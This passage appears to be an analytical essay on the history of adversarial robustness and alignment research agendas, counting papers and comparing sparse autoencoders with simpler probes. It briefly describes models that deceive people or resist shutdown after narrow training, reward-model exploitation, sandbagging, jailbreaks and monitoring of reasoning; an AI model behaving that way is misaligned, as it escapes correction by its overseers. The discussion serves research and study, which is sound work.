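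Machine learning has grown so quickly that the share of papers on adversarial robustness has probably fallen, though the number of people working on it may have hardly changed.

The mix of subjects has changed too. The August 2026 papers listed by Waseda University still cover image classifiers, malware detectors and traffic signs, but they also cover safeguards on language models, AI agents and robots that take written instructions. None of the 20 papers that the program rated most typical is about a text-only language model. But a program trained on the older list will tend to pick papers like the ones on it, so the shift towards language models is probably larger than it appears from this selection.

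A narrower area shows the same growth followed by a plateau. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), a review of attacks on models that use tables of data, found that publications rose steadily from 2018 to 2021 and then stabilised. Some evidence also suggests that research has moved from defence to attack. According to *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026), a 2020 survey of adversarial examples cited 45 papers on defences and 27 on attacks, while a 2026 survey cited 31 and 56. But each survey chooses its own papers, and one from 2023 leaned even further towards attacks, with 7 papers on defences and 25 on attacks.

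### A harder version of the problem

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that the move to language models has made matters worse. Much of their argument compares the old problem with the new one. Their position paper first appeared as *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* and was published at ICML 2026 under a blunter title, *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*.

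| | Image classifier | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker wants | A wrong label | A harmful answer, which nobody can define formally |
| What the attacker may change | Each number in the image, by up to 8/255 | Any part of the text, and in some studies the model itself |
| How researchers find attacks | Gradients lead to strong attacks automatically | Gradients help much less because text comes in separate units, and people often find the strongest attacks by hand |
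| How researchers measure success | They count correct labels | They often ask another language model to judge the answers |

The last row allows circular evaluation, because a defence that uses a filter much like the judge can get a nearly perfect score and still miss whatever the judge misses. Developers also update many commercial models without notice, so another team may be unable to repeat a result.

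Rando and colleagues discuss several objections. One is that researchers have moved from a toy problem to real security, which was always going to be harder. Another is that preventing a harmful answer may be easier than classifying images correctly, because the model should not give that answer in any context. They reply that a request can be split into many innocent-looking parts, so it is still hard to establish that a model will never help. Some people think several layers of safeguards may be enough even if none is perfect. Rando and colleagues accept that these have helped protect users, but say such complex systems are very hard for outsiders to test properly.

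The most damaging objection to the 2026 title is that newer models are harder to attack. Rando and colleagues agree that this may generally be true, but they distinguish typical attacks from the worst case, where they see barely any improvement. Their evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than "no progress", namely that the worst-case problem is still open and current tests are too weak to measure how much progress has been made on it.

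They recommend that researchers who want scientific understanding work on small, formally defined problems, as the field did with images. The history of image defences only partly supports this advice. A precise definition did not produce a solution in ten years, but it let people find out quickly when a proposed defence had failed. In the 2024 talk, Carlini estimated that he could check an image defence in two days, and did not think anyone could do the same for a language model.

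### Why safety researchers wanted robust models

Researchers concerned with AI safety took an early interest in adversarial examples. Krakovna (2017) discussed them in *Machine Learning Security at ICLR 2017*, written for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks. The article raised the practical concern that altered images still fooled models after being printed and photographed, which could matter for self-driving cars.

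*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, 2021) made robustness the first of four research problems in its safety programme, followed by monitoring, alignment and the safety of the wider systems in which people use AI. The paper emphasised long-term risks, rare and extreme events, and problems that greater capabilities could make worse. Robustness fitted these priorities because a powerful system has to withstand unusual situations and deliberate attacks that its training data did not cover. Because the paper listed robustness separately from alignment, someone could work on safety in this sense without working on alignment.

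Adversarial robustness has a more direct connection to alignment, because many alignment methods use a second model to train or check the main one. For example, a reward model scores the main model's answers, and training pushes the main model towards high scores. If some bad answers also get high scores, the main model will tend to learn to produce them. These answers are adversarial examples for the reward model, produced by the main model without anyone intending an attack.

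*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, sets out this argument. It rates the risk as high when the second model supplies the training signal and as low to medium when it only checks the finished system. It also says that people in AI safety had often assumed the problem would disappear as models became more capable. FAR.AI's counterexample was KataGo, a program that plays Go better than any human. FAR.AI researchers trained an opponent with less than 14% of the computing power used for KataGo, and it won 97% of games against a superhuman version. The researchers acknowledged that Go is only one game, but it is a demanding test because such programs are built to beat opponents.

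FAR.AI guessed that there was a 20% chance researchers would solve adversarial robustness before AI transforms society, a 45% chance they would solve it afterwards and a 35% chance they never would.

### Whether safety researchers left earlier

Although FAR.AI thought the problem mattered a great deal, it did not recommend more work on the usual defences. Machine learning researchers had already studied the subject a lot and made only modest progress. FAR.AI was more interested in alignment methods that would still work if some of the models involved could be fooled, partly because few people were studying such methods.

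This was in March 2023, when the number of papers on adversarial examples was still growing quickly and the CIFAR-10 record was about to rise again. FAR.AI's account suggests that safety researchers were looking beyond standard defences while large numbers of machine learning researchers were still working on them, though one organisation's priorities are weak evidence about a whole field. In Carlini's account of 2020, the subject's popularity kept attracting submissions, including many with broken defences, whereas FAR.AI gave that popularity as a reason to work on something else.

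In about 2024, Carlini similarly advised alignment researchers to avoid any problem that can't be solved without also solving adversarial examples. This advice is hard to follow if training does turn the main model into an attacker. Carlini also defended thinking about attackers, arguing that a model is unlikely to misbehave by chance if a determined adversary can't make it misbehave.

There is no sign that safety researchers then abandoned the subject. Attacks on the safeguards of language models brought back much the same problem, with more obvious practical stakes, and some of the same people worked on the new version. Two of the four people who wrote the 2026 position paper, Rando and Carlini, work at Anthropic. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) describes the original problem in alignment terms. Safety researchers seem to have lost interest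 in the standard defences somewhat earlier than the rest of machine learning, but both groups kept returning to the problem those defences were meant to solve.

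## How many alignment agendas survive, and how fast their paper counts move

Adversarial robustness is a single problem, so its history can't show how often alignment agendas end. Measuring that requires lists of the agendas active in different years. The *Shallow review* comes closest, with editions for 2023, 2024 and 2025, each meant to cover the public technical work on AI safety.

### Three editions, three ways of searching

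In 2023 an agenda qualified for the list if the main compiler had heard of it and at least one person had recently worked on it. A typical entry gave a one-sentence summary, an explanation of how the work would reduce risk, some names, a guess at the number of full-time staff, and links to outputs and critics.

*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* builds on the previous list. Its compilers spent about an hour on each entry. They also scraped every Alignment Forum post, looked through the top 100 by votes and novelty, and searched arXiv and machine learning conferences for academic work they would otherwise have missed. They included whatever seemed relevant to them.

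Arb Research put much more effort into the 2025 edition, spending about two hours on each entry. As *Methodology* describes, the team gathered every arXiv paper with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in its title or abstract, all the papers of about 120 safety researchers, and every Alignment Forum post. A language model first sorted more than 3,000 links, and people then reviewed the results by hand. Ten friends read the draft, and the team asked 50 researchers to check the parts they knew best.

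The number of links grew from about 200 in 2023 to 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025. Arb Research says this is because the team looked harder and the field has grown, but doesn't say how much each contributed. *Methodology* puts the field's growth at around 20% a year, which would account for an increase from 200 links to only 288. By another count, described below, the number of safety papers on arXiv grew 4.3-fold over the same two years, enough to explain the whole increase. Both figures could be right if the 20% refers to people. Many of the extra papers would then come from researchers who publish on safety only once, as most authors in Roytburg and Miller's data did.

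Some of the links also have the wrong titles. A commenter from AE Studio, a company with its own entry in the 2025 edition, reported that the titles of all three outputs listed there seemed to have been made up by a language model, although the links worked.

A bigger problem for measuring survival is that what counts as an entry changed. Many of the 2023 and 2024 entries were for a person or an organisation, such as the interpretability start-up Leap. In 2025 Arb Research grouped work more by type of solution and less by who led it, so an organisation could lose its entry even if its work hadn't changed.

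### What the Graveyard records

The "Graveyard" at the end of each of the last two editions mostly lists organisations that have closed rather than agendas that have died out.

The Graveyard in *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* includes the Future of Humanity Institute (an Oxford research centre that closed that year), the agent foundations team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and two OpenAI teams. It also includes David Krueger's laboratory at Cambridge, but the laboratory had moved to Mila, a research institute in Montreal, and the same edition lists it there as active.

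The OpenAI teams also caused some confusion. A reader asked whether the Superalignment team was gone or only its name. One of the compilers answered that the team was gone but others in the community were still working on its agenda, and the reader agreed. The compilers evidently meant to track ideas, but it is much easier to notice that a team has closed than that people have stopped working on an idea.

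Only one item in the 2024 Graveyard, a project on how language models interact with each other, is clearly one of the 48 agendas on the 2023 list. If it were the only one to end in a year, annual retention would be 47/48 and the half-life about 33 years, which is far too long to be credible. The 2025 Graveyard is no more helpful. According to *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, it includes half of FAIR, Meta's AI research laboratory, and "science of evals", the study of how to test models well. Most endings must go unreported, so finding them requires comparing the lists.

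### Matching the entries by hand

The figures below come from matching the agenda entries in the three editions by hand, excluding the sections on whole laboratories and miscellaneous organisations. Activation engineering, which changes a model's internal signals to steer its output, appears twice in the 2023 list but is counted once. There are 48 entries for 2023, 46 for 2024 and 74 for 2025.

Only 12 of the 48 agenda names from 2023 are still recognisable in 2025, including natural abstractions, mild optimisation and causal abstractions. This is 25% after two years, which corresponds to a half-life of one year. But many of the missing agendas still appear in 2025 under other names.

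| Name in 2023 | Name in 2025 | What the researchers do |
|---|---|---|
| Prosaic alignment | Iterative alignment | Adjust existing models by training them towards better outputs |
| Eliciting model anomalies | Model psychopathology | Collect strange behaviour that a theory of language models should explain |
| Externalised reasoning oversight | Chain of thought monitoring | Check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour |
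| Social-instinct AGI | Brainlike-AGI safety | Work out how the brain produces social instincts, and adapt the result for AI |
| DeepMind scalable alignment | Debate | Have AI systems argue with each other to help people judge their work |
| ARC Theory | Heuristic explanations | Formalise explanations of a network's behaviour to predict rare failures |

The debate entry shows why summaries are a better guide than titles. Its explanation of how the work would help is almost word for word the one that appeared under DeepMind's name two years earlier.

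Entries also merged and split. Two agendas from 2023 on proving that an AI system's actions are safe merged into one, called guaranteed-safe AI. The 2023 list had two entries for testing models, one on capabilities and one on deliberately provoking bad behaviour. The 2025 list has 12 such entries, including separate ones for deception, scheming and sandbagging (a model hiding what it can do).

An agenda has a *clear successor* if a later edition has an entry with the same aim and much the same approach, even under a different name. It has a *possible successor* if a broader entry includes only some of its people or part of its aim, or if its own entry remains but has no outputs. Otherwise it has no successor. In each row, the lower retention figure includes only clear successors, and the higher one includes both kinds.

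| Interval | Agendas at the start | Clear successor | Possible successor | No successor | Annual retention | Half-life in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to 2024 | 48 | 37 | 3 | 8 | 0.77–0.83 | 2.7–3.8 |
| 2024 to 2025 | 46 | 30 | 9 | 7 | 0.65–0.85 | 1.6–4.2 |
| 2023 to 2025 | 48 | 26 | 8 | 14 | 0.74–0.84 | 2.3–4.0 |

The last row is the most useful because it covers the longest period. It suggests that half of all alignment agendas disappear within about two to four years. Someone else matching the same lists would decide some cases differently, and three more or three fewer clear successors would change the lower estimate of 2.3 years by up to half a year.

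The lists give no good evidence that agendas began to end faster. The proportion with no successor hardly changed, at 17% in the first year and 15% in the second. The proportion with a clear successor fell from 77% to 65%, but the difference is in the middle column, which tripled when Arb Research rearranged the categories.

Shard theory is an example of a possible successor. Its researchers treated an agent as a bundle of separate influences on its behaviour and asked how training could favour the friendly ones. The 2025 edition has no entry for shard theory. Surprisingly, it still includes a method that the 2024 edition listed under shard theory, gradient routing, which confines what a network learns from certain data to chosen parts of the network. The method now appears under unlearning, the removal of knowledge from a trained model.

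The 14 agendas with no successor include imitation learning (training models on recordings of human behaviour), cyborgism (combining people and language models into better alignment researchers) and performative prediction (the study of forecasts that influence what they forecast). One team that had tried to characterise a sudden jump in AI capabilities had published a postmortem by the time the 2023 edition came out. Conjecture, a company that wanted AI to reason in roughly human steps, was still active in 2025 but had no public output that year, so its agenda is at worst dormant.

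Small agendas were more likely to disappear. The 2023 edition estimates staff numbers for many entries. Nine of the 20 agendas with five people or fewer have no successor in 2025, compared with two of the 13 larger ones. The smallest agendas can end when one person leaves, but some last. Steve Byrnes was the only full-time researcher on social-instinct AGI in 2023 and was still publishing on it two years later.

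The half-life formula doesn't account for this difference. As the fragile agendas disappear, the survivors should on average last longer than the formula predicts. But new agendas usually start small.

### Agendas that came back

An agenda can also seem dormant one year and return the next. In 2024 the compilers put Anthropic's externalised reasoning oversight among the agendas without public outputs. A year later, Arb Research counted 17 outputs under chain of thought monitoring, which has the same central idea. In between, companies had released models that write out long reasoning before they answer, which probably revived the agenda by giving researchers something to monitor.

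Safety scaffolds, which surround a model with classifiers, monitors and other barriers, followed a similar course. The agenda had an entry in 2023, had none of its own in 2024, and returned in 2025 as "safeguards", with six outputs.

Agendas are sometimes missing from an edition by mistake. The 2024 edition initially left out Byrnes's agenda, and the compilers restored it after Byrnes pointed out the omission in a comment. With only 48 agendas, each such omission lowers measured retention by two percentage points.

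Neural networks took much longer than a year to recover from their decline in the 1990s. If alignment agendas can also recover after a long decline, some of the 14 without successors may revive when models improve or a new researcher takes them up.

### Old aims and new topics

People on alignment forums disagree sharply about how much the field changes. One complaint is that there are basically no new agendas. The introduction to the 2023 edition claimed instead that the live agendas had changed completely over the previous five years. Its compiler expected a couple of the 2023 agendas to still be around in 2028.

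The retention figures don't fit complete turnover very well. At an annual retention of 0.74, about 22% of agendas would survive five years, and at 0.84 about 42% would, so between 10 and 20 of the 48 agendas from 2023 should still be active in 2028. Matching agendas by name gives a retention of 0.5, which would leave only one or two, so the compiler's impression of complete turnover is close to what someone would get by looking at names. A footnote makes an exception for aims so broad that they are vague, such as understanding how an AI system represents the world.

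*Emergent misalignment* is the best evidence that some alignment agendas are new. Researchers found that training a language model on one narrow bad task can make it behave badly in general. Such a model may deceive people, resist being shut down, give harmful advice or express extremist sympathies, although nobody trained it to do these things. Arb Research describes emergent misalignment as a new agenda and lists 17 outputs for about one year.

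Seventeen outputs is a lot for that edition, where the median across the 74 entries is 8.5 and only eight have more than 17. The work also had an obvious path to reducing risk. If developers can predict when narrow training will have broad effects, they can detect or prevent those effects. A model might also have a general tendency towards good behaviour that training could strengthen.

There is a good case that emergent misalignment isn't a new agenda. It is a new finding about an old concern, that a system will generalise from its training in ways its developers didn't intend, and the 2023 edition already listed several agendas about keeping a model's goals stable in new situations. Arb Research files it under "model psychology", a part of the list that Arb describes as things people happen to be doing. By the definitions used here, it looks more like a topic than an agenda, since many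 papers share the phenomenon but not necessarily a plan.

The reply is somewhat weaker if it applies to everything. Almost all safety work serves an aim that somebody wrote down years ago, so a critic who counts an agenda as new only if its aim is new will hardly ever find one. Machine learning would look stagnant by the same standard, because diffusion models would count as more work on generating images, and capsule networks as more work on recognising them.

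New topics arrive quickly. The 2025 list has entries on inoculation prompting, in which developers ask for mild misbehaviour during training so that it doesn't spread, and on how stories about AI affect the models that learn from them. Like emergent misalignment, these topics have no obvious equivalent in 2023. It is harder to say how many of the 74 entries are new topics, because some, like the dozen on testing models, come from splitting older entries, and others cover academic work that earlier searches missed.

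### A timeline of events

Two years is a short period for studying how agendas end. In 2022, Kirchner and colleagues collected alignment research from several sources and used software to group it. They found a quickly growing field with several subfields emerging in parallel, but a grouping made at one date can't show which of them last.

A dataset from 2026 covers a much longer period, from 2005 to June 2026. It documents 323 events, such as the founding of an organisation, a notable publication or a grant. The compiler recorded each event's year, the people or organisation involved, the source and a level of confidence, and sorted the events into 18 research and policy directions. A separate part contains arXiv paper counts for 23 directions, obtained by searching titles and abstracts for sets of phrases.

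From these data the compiler distinguishes three fates for a direction.

- *Rising*: interpretability, tests of dangerous capabilities, and AI control.
- *Absorbed*: reward modelling, in which a system learns what people prefer, and value learning. Both became part of ordinary machine learning.
- *Faded*: agent foundations, and early "macrostrategy", the broad philosophical study of risks to humanity's future.

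The compiler also concludes that research directions rarely just die out. This has some support, because the event list and the paper counts often disagree about whether a direction is still active. Value learning, for example, has no event after 2021, but matching papers continued to appear until at least 2025. However, a keyword search can easily make an inactive direction look active, and the compiler considers "value learning" a noisy phrase because it also matches unrelated work.

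The three fates are a reasonable description, but the dataset doesn't test them. The compiler gives no numerical rule for when a direction has faded, and describes the explanations as interpretation. All three rising directions also began in 2020 or later, so they have had little time to fade, just as topics that surged at the machine learning conferences in 2023 had little time to fall before the data ended.

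The number of events is an even weaker measure of activity, as the compiler acknowledges. Foundations and strategy fell from 67% of events in 2005–2013 to 6% in 2024–2026, but the 67% is only six of nine events. The compiler also researched recent years in far more detail, and lists 24 new organisations for 2024, the most of any year, partly because a published study of the field's growth made them easy to find.

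Many of the dataset's research milestones for 2024 and 2025 come from the *Shallow review*, so these two sources are not independent either. If both show that interpretability or control is rising, that is partly one observation counted twice.

### How fast the paper counts grew

The paper counts in the same dataset are more useful for comparing speed. To avoid counting a paper more than once, the compiler ran one combined search for safety phrases. This *safety corpus* had 351 papers in 2021, 427 in 2022, 890 in 2023, 2,191 in 2024 and 3,813 in 2025. A separate interpretability search for "mechanistic interpretability", "sparse autoencoders" and "probing" found 69, 81, 125, 257 and 657 papers in the same years. The conference totals in the table come from Khanbayov and Kurban.

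| | 2021 | 2025 | Multiplied by | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety corpus | 351 | 3,813 | 10.9 | 82% |
| Interpretability search | 69 | 657 | 9.5 | 76% |
| All papers at the five machine learning conferences | 7,875 | 19,800 | 2.5 | 26% |

Measured growth in interpretability depends on the baseline. The number of papers grew by a factor of 9.5. Relative to the number of conference papers, it grew by a factor of 3.8, which would be a large increase for a machine learning topic. Relative to the size of the safety corpus, it fell by 12%.

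The choice of years matters almost as much. For every 100 papers in the safety corpus, the interpretability search found 20 in 2021, 14 in 2023, 12 in 2024 and 17 in 2025. That ratio fell between 2021 and 2025 but rose by about 23% between 2023 and 2025.

A topic's share of the safety corpus is the better measure of whether alignment researchers change direction, because it reflects choices within the field. Comparing paper counts with the conferences is better for measuring whether machine learning as a whole is paying more attention to a topic such as interpretability. That comparison would make alignment look unusually changeable, because safety research as a whole grew 4.3 times relative to the conferences, so nearly every topic in it would appear to surge.

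A topic with steady output also loses share faster in safety research than at the conferences. With the safety corpus growing by 82% a year, the topic's share halves in

ln(2) / ln(1.82) = 1.2 years

At the conferences' 26% annual growth, a machine learning topic with constant output loses half its share of papers in 3.0 years. An alignment agenda with constant output would lose share more than twice as fast, so it could appear to be dying even though its researchers were publishing as much as ever. Comparisons of falling shares in the two fields need to correct for this difference in growth first.

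### The same label at the same conferences

Khanbayov and Kurban avoid the problem of different denominators by counting mechanistic interpretability papers at the five conferences, where the topic competes with everything else in machine learning.

| Topic and period | Papers in the first year | Papers in the last year | Count multiplied by | Share multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic interpretability, 2023–2025 | 13 of 12,121 | 100 of 19,800 | 7.7 | 4.7 |
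| Language models, 2023–2025 | 944 of 12,121 | 3,720 of 19,800 | 3.9 | 2.4 |
| Diffusion models, 2022–2024 | 128 of 8,733 | 1,696 of 14,399 | 13 | 8.0 |

Mechanistic interpretability started from 13 papers and had only 27 in 2024, so most of its increase came in the last year. It grew faster than language models over the same two years, but more slowly than diffusion models during their surge. Starting from so few papers makes a large multiple easier to reach. The best-known technical topic in alignment therefore grew quickly, but within the range of ordinary machine learning topics.

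Growth on arXiv was slower. The interpretability search found 5.3 times as many papers there in 2025 as in 2023, compared with 7.7 times at the conferences. Papers can take months to pass review, so the conferences may have been catching up with earlier work. Authors may also have started using the label "interpretability" for research they would previously have called something else.

### Why the fields remain hard to compare

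The most basic weakness of the arXiv searches is that a search for one research direction can return papers outside the safety corpus. A paper on sparse autoencoders that never uses a safety phrase, for example, appears in the interpretability count but not in the safety corpus. The ratio of the 657 interpretability papers to the safety corpus, 17%, is therefore not interpretability's share of safety research and is only a rough guide to changes over time. The searches for individual directions also overlap. Activation steering falls inside interpretability, for example, so adding up the directions would count some papers twice.

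The totals depend heavily on the choice of search phrases. When the compiler dropped the single word "interpretability", the count for that direction fell severalfold, because the word had been matching many general machine learning papers. Each earlier revision had widened the searches, and the compiler attributes much of the apparent jump in the counts to this.

The compiler then ran the same final search for every year, which stops a change of method from looking like growth. The search may still miss papers written before anyone coined the phrase it looks for, which would make the early totals too low and the growth too high. Counts for the latest year can instead make growth look too low, because the data may be incomplete. When a reader of *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* suggested that the growth in organisations and staff was levelling off, the author replied that the data stopped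 in September, before all of the year's new organisations could be included.

The survival estimates have no equivalent for machine learning. The closest match would be the fraction of Khanbayov and Kurban's 223 topics from 2022 that still had ten papers a few years later, but they tested for growth rather than survival. Alignment agendas last longer than most of Vasan and West's keywords but not as long as most of Zhou and colleagues' broad topics. One would expect this order from how broad each unit is alone, whatever the researchers were doing.

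The minimum size also differs. An agenda can stay in the *Shallow review* with one researcher and a few posts, whereas a machine learning topic needed ten conference papers in a year to enter Khanbayov and Kurban's test. Of the 26 agendas from 2023 with clear successors, 13 have fewer than ten outputs under the matching entry in 2025, even counting blog posts. The machine learning threshold would have excluded them. Alignment looks more stable because its lists include agendas that are barely active.

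The short period matters most, because three editions cover only two annual changes and machine learning methods can take much longer than that to rise and fall. GANs appeared in 2014, and diffusion models overtook them in 2021. Comparing GANs in 2016 and 2018 would have shown more papers, better images and no sign of decline. Many of the alignment agendas that survived from 2023 to 2025 could be at the same stage.

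## Sparse autoencoders: an alignment method put to the same kind of test

Sparse autoencoders offer a closer comparison with machine learning than lists of agendas do, because they are a single method that researchers re-tested against simpler ones, as others had done with GANs and neural architecture search. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that splits a language model's internal signals into parts that people can try to name. Many interpretability researchers adopted SAEs in 2023 and 2024, and one of the leading teams publicly lowered the method's priority in March 2025.

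### Splitting an activation into features

Every layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers, called an activation, for each word or piece of a word. A single number in the list seldom has a clear meaning. The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis: the model represents each concept as a direction, and these directions overlap because there are more concepts than numbers in the list. Each number then helps represent many concepts.

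An SAE is meant to recover these directions. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, write its two parts as follows, where x is the activation:

encoder: z = σ(x · W_enc + b_enc)

decoder: x̂ = z · W_dec + b_dec

The list z is much longer than x, and each entry gives the strength of one *feature*. Training sets the numbers in W and b, and the function σ turns weak responses into zeros. Each row of W_dec is the direction of one feature, so the decoder rebuilds the activation by adding up the directions of the active features. Training minimises

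loss = |x − x̂|² + λ · (number of non-zero entries in z)

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises every active feature, and λ sets the balance between them.

In an invented example, an activation has two numbers and the model uses three concepts. Baseball has the direction (1, 0), French text (−0.5, 0.87) and questions (−0.5, −0.87). The first number alone is ambiguous because all three concepts affect it. If the activation is (2.1, 0.2), baseball at a strength of 2.1 gives (2.1, 0), which is close. Adding French text at 0.23 and raising baseball to 2.22 gives (2.1, 0.2).

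| Active features | Squared error | Loss if λ = 0.1 | Loss if λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseball | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Baseball and French | 0 | 0.20 | 0.02 |

The loss favours the simpler description when λ is large and the exact one when λ is small, but we can't tell from the loss which description matches what the model is doing.

Real SAEs are far larger. One that Jørgensen and Hansen used has about 131,000 features, of which roughly 11 are active at a time. To label a feature, researchers usually have another language model read the passages that activate it and write a short description. They can also steer the model being studied by fixing a feature at a high strength while that model writes.

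Arb Research summarises the safety case for SAEs as the hope that splitting activations into basic components could help people identify deception and other misbehaviour. An SAE might reveal a problem that nobody had thought to look for, because it is trained without labels, whereas an ordinary deception classifier needs labelled examples of deception.

### From two papers to a crowded topic

Jørgensen and Hansen trace the method to lecture notes by Andrew Ng from 2011. It became popular for language models after two papers in autumn 2023, one by Cunningham and colleagues and one by Anthropic, *Towards Monosemanticity*. In May 2024, Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. In July, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a large collection of pretrained SAEs for its open Gemma 2 models. In a progress update from this period, Google DeepMind's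 interpretability team said its two main goals were doing more basic science on SAEs and scaling them to larger models.

New designs followed quickly. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) lists the original from October 2023 and seven more from April to December 2024. As with the many GAN losses, researchers had no good way to tell which were real improvements. Nobody knows the true list of concepts in a language model, so they mostly measured how accurately an SAE rebuilt activations with a given number of active features. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues) reported a clear improvement over earlier training methods by this measure. When Kantamneni and colleagues later used all eight designs to classify text, the newer ones did slightly better, but the trend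 was not statistically significant.

### AxBench: finding and steering 500 concepts

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, January 2025) compared SAEs with other ways of detecting a concept in text and of steering a model towards it. The tests used 500 concepts from the published labels of Gemma Scope features and covered two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models. For each concept, the competing methods had 144 training examples, half with the concept and half without.

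The simplest competitor, difference in means, finds a direction w by subtraction:

w = (average activation with the concept) − (average activation without it)

Researchers detect the concept by multiplying a new activation by w, and steer the model by adding a multiple of w to the activation. A linear probe also uses a single direction, but it learns the direction that best separates the two groups of examples.

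For steering, a language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so any zero makes the overall score zero. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 3 / (½ + ½ + 1) = 1.5. The detection score is the chance that a method ranks a text with the concept above a text without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

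| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting (asking a model in words) | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (training a small set of added parameters) | – | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | – |
| SAE, feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, feature chosen with the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

SAEs beat linear probes at steering but were far behind prompting. Wu and colleagues acknowledged that the labels were at least partly to blame for the poor results, and the labels largely explain the low detection score. Suitable features often existed, but their published descriptions were wrong or too narrow. When Wu and colleagues used the training examples to choose a feature, about 90% of the detection gap between SAEs and difference in means disappeared. Even with features chosen this way, SAEs did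 no better than a classifier that counted words, and the better detection did not improve steering.

### Probing in difficult conditions

Kantamneni and colleagues tested SAEs on a task where they expected SAEs to do well. They collected 113 yes-or-no classification datasets, with questions such as whether a headline appeared on a front page. They made the task harder in four ways: fewer training examples, unequal class sizes, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data. If SAE features correspond to real concepts, a classifier that uses only a few of them should be less affected by these problems.

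Kantamneni and colleagues built each SAE probe by choosing the 16 or 128 features whose average strength differed most between the two classes and training a classifier on those. The baselines were five standard classifiers trained on the raw activations. In the main test, they imitated a researcher who trains several classifiers and keeps the one that does best on validation data. They ran this test with and without SAE probes among the options.

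Under normal conditions this procedure selected an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average test accuracy fell slightly. SAE probes also gave no meaningful average gain when data was scarce or unbalanced. Validation data would be misleading when labels were wrong or test data was shifted, so the team compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression, a standard linear probe. The SAE probe again had no advantage, and it often did worse on shifted data. One feature detected the phrase "living room" with a score of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 after translation into French, because it responded more to the English words than to the idea.

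The choice of baseline mattered as much here as it had in architecture search. An earlier Anthropic study of one dataset found a slight advantage for SAEs when it combined features from the whole prompt instead of using only the last word. When Kantamneni and colleagues made the same change, the share of comparisons that SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. They then gave the baseline a good way to combine information from the whole prompt too, and the SAE share fell to 8.7%.

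In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the team says it wanted SAEs to succeed, but that promising results kept disappearing when it looked harder for a strong baseline.

### DeepMind changes its priorities

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a similar test on a single safety problem, detecting whether a user wants help with something harmful. They trained classifiers on 4,046 prompts, some with jailbreaks (wordings designed to get around a model's safeguards). The final test used 3,850 prompts from other sources, with different jailbreaks. It also included harmless requests that looked harmful, such as asking the model to repeat a dangerous instruction in capital letters.

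- A linear probe scored 1.0 on the training data and about 0.999 on the new data.
- A probe using one SAE feature could not even fit the training data.
- A probe using about 20 features fitted the training data but did noticeably worse on the new prompts.
- Further training of the SAE on conversations closed only about half the gap.

A linear probe that received an SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activation also scored 0.048 lower on the new data, or 0.039 lower after the extra training. The SAEs had evidently discarded some of the relevant information.

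The team gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority and suggested that the interpretability field had invested too much in it. Smith and colleagues said their own results alone would not have justified this decision. They also relied on work by Wu and colleagues and by Kantamneni and colleagues, and on a 2024 study in which SAEs did worse than simpler methods at removing dangerous knowledge from a model. They were most worried that so much effort had produced so few clear successes. They kept SAEs as a tool and said they might return to researching them if someone made progress on the main problems.

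These re-tests are not fully independent, because Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, worked on both the DeepMind study and the one by Kantamneni and colleagues. They had also helped develop Gated SAEs and Gemma Scope, so they had little reason to want a negative result, which makes the findings more convincing.

### What the tests left out

All three studies began with a concept researchers had already chosen and could illustrate with labelled examples. SAEs had appealed to supporters partly because they might find things nobody had thought of. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) still calls them powerful for this purpose. It credits them with showing that models represent whether they know facts about a person or thing, extracting a model's hidden goal, and revealing that a model plans ahead.

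The re-tests also contain some evidence of this kind. While examining SAE features, Smith and colleagues noticed that only their harmless prompts contained questions, so a classifier could have succeeded by detecting questions instead of harm. They corrected the data before training any probes, which means the linear probe also benefited from what the SAEs had revealed. An SAE feature led Kantamneni and colleagues to discover that many sentences in a well-known grammar dataset were mislabeled. But they later found that logistic regression could identify such errors too, so a discovery made with an SAE is weak evidence that the SAE was necessary.

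The choice of task is also open to criticism. Smith and colleagues had expected a few well-chosen SAE features to work better on new data than a linear probe. After their experiments, they were no longer sure that this would be true even of a perfect SAE, because "harmful intent" might not be a simple combination of a model's basic concepts. Kantamneni and colleagues also described probing as only a proxy for usefulness.

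Jørgensen and Hansen replied to AxBench in May 2026. They matched SAE features to topics using posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, whose users tag their own questions. They discarded rare topics, as well as features that had little effect on the model's output, and kept the 50 best matches. On several forums, the selected features steered Gemma 2 about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but usually less well than prompting. When they tested 100 random features with the usual labels, their results largely agreed with AxBench's.

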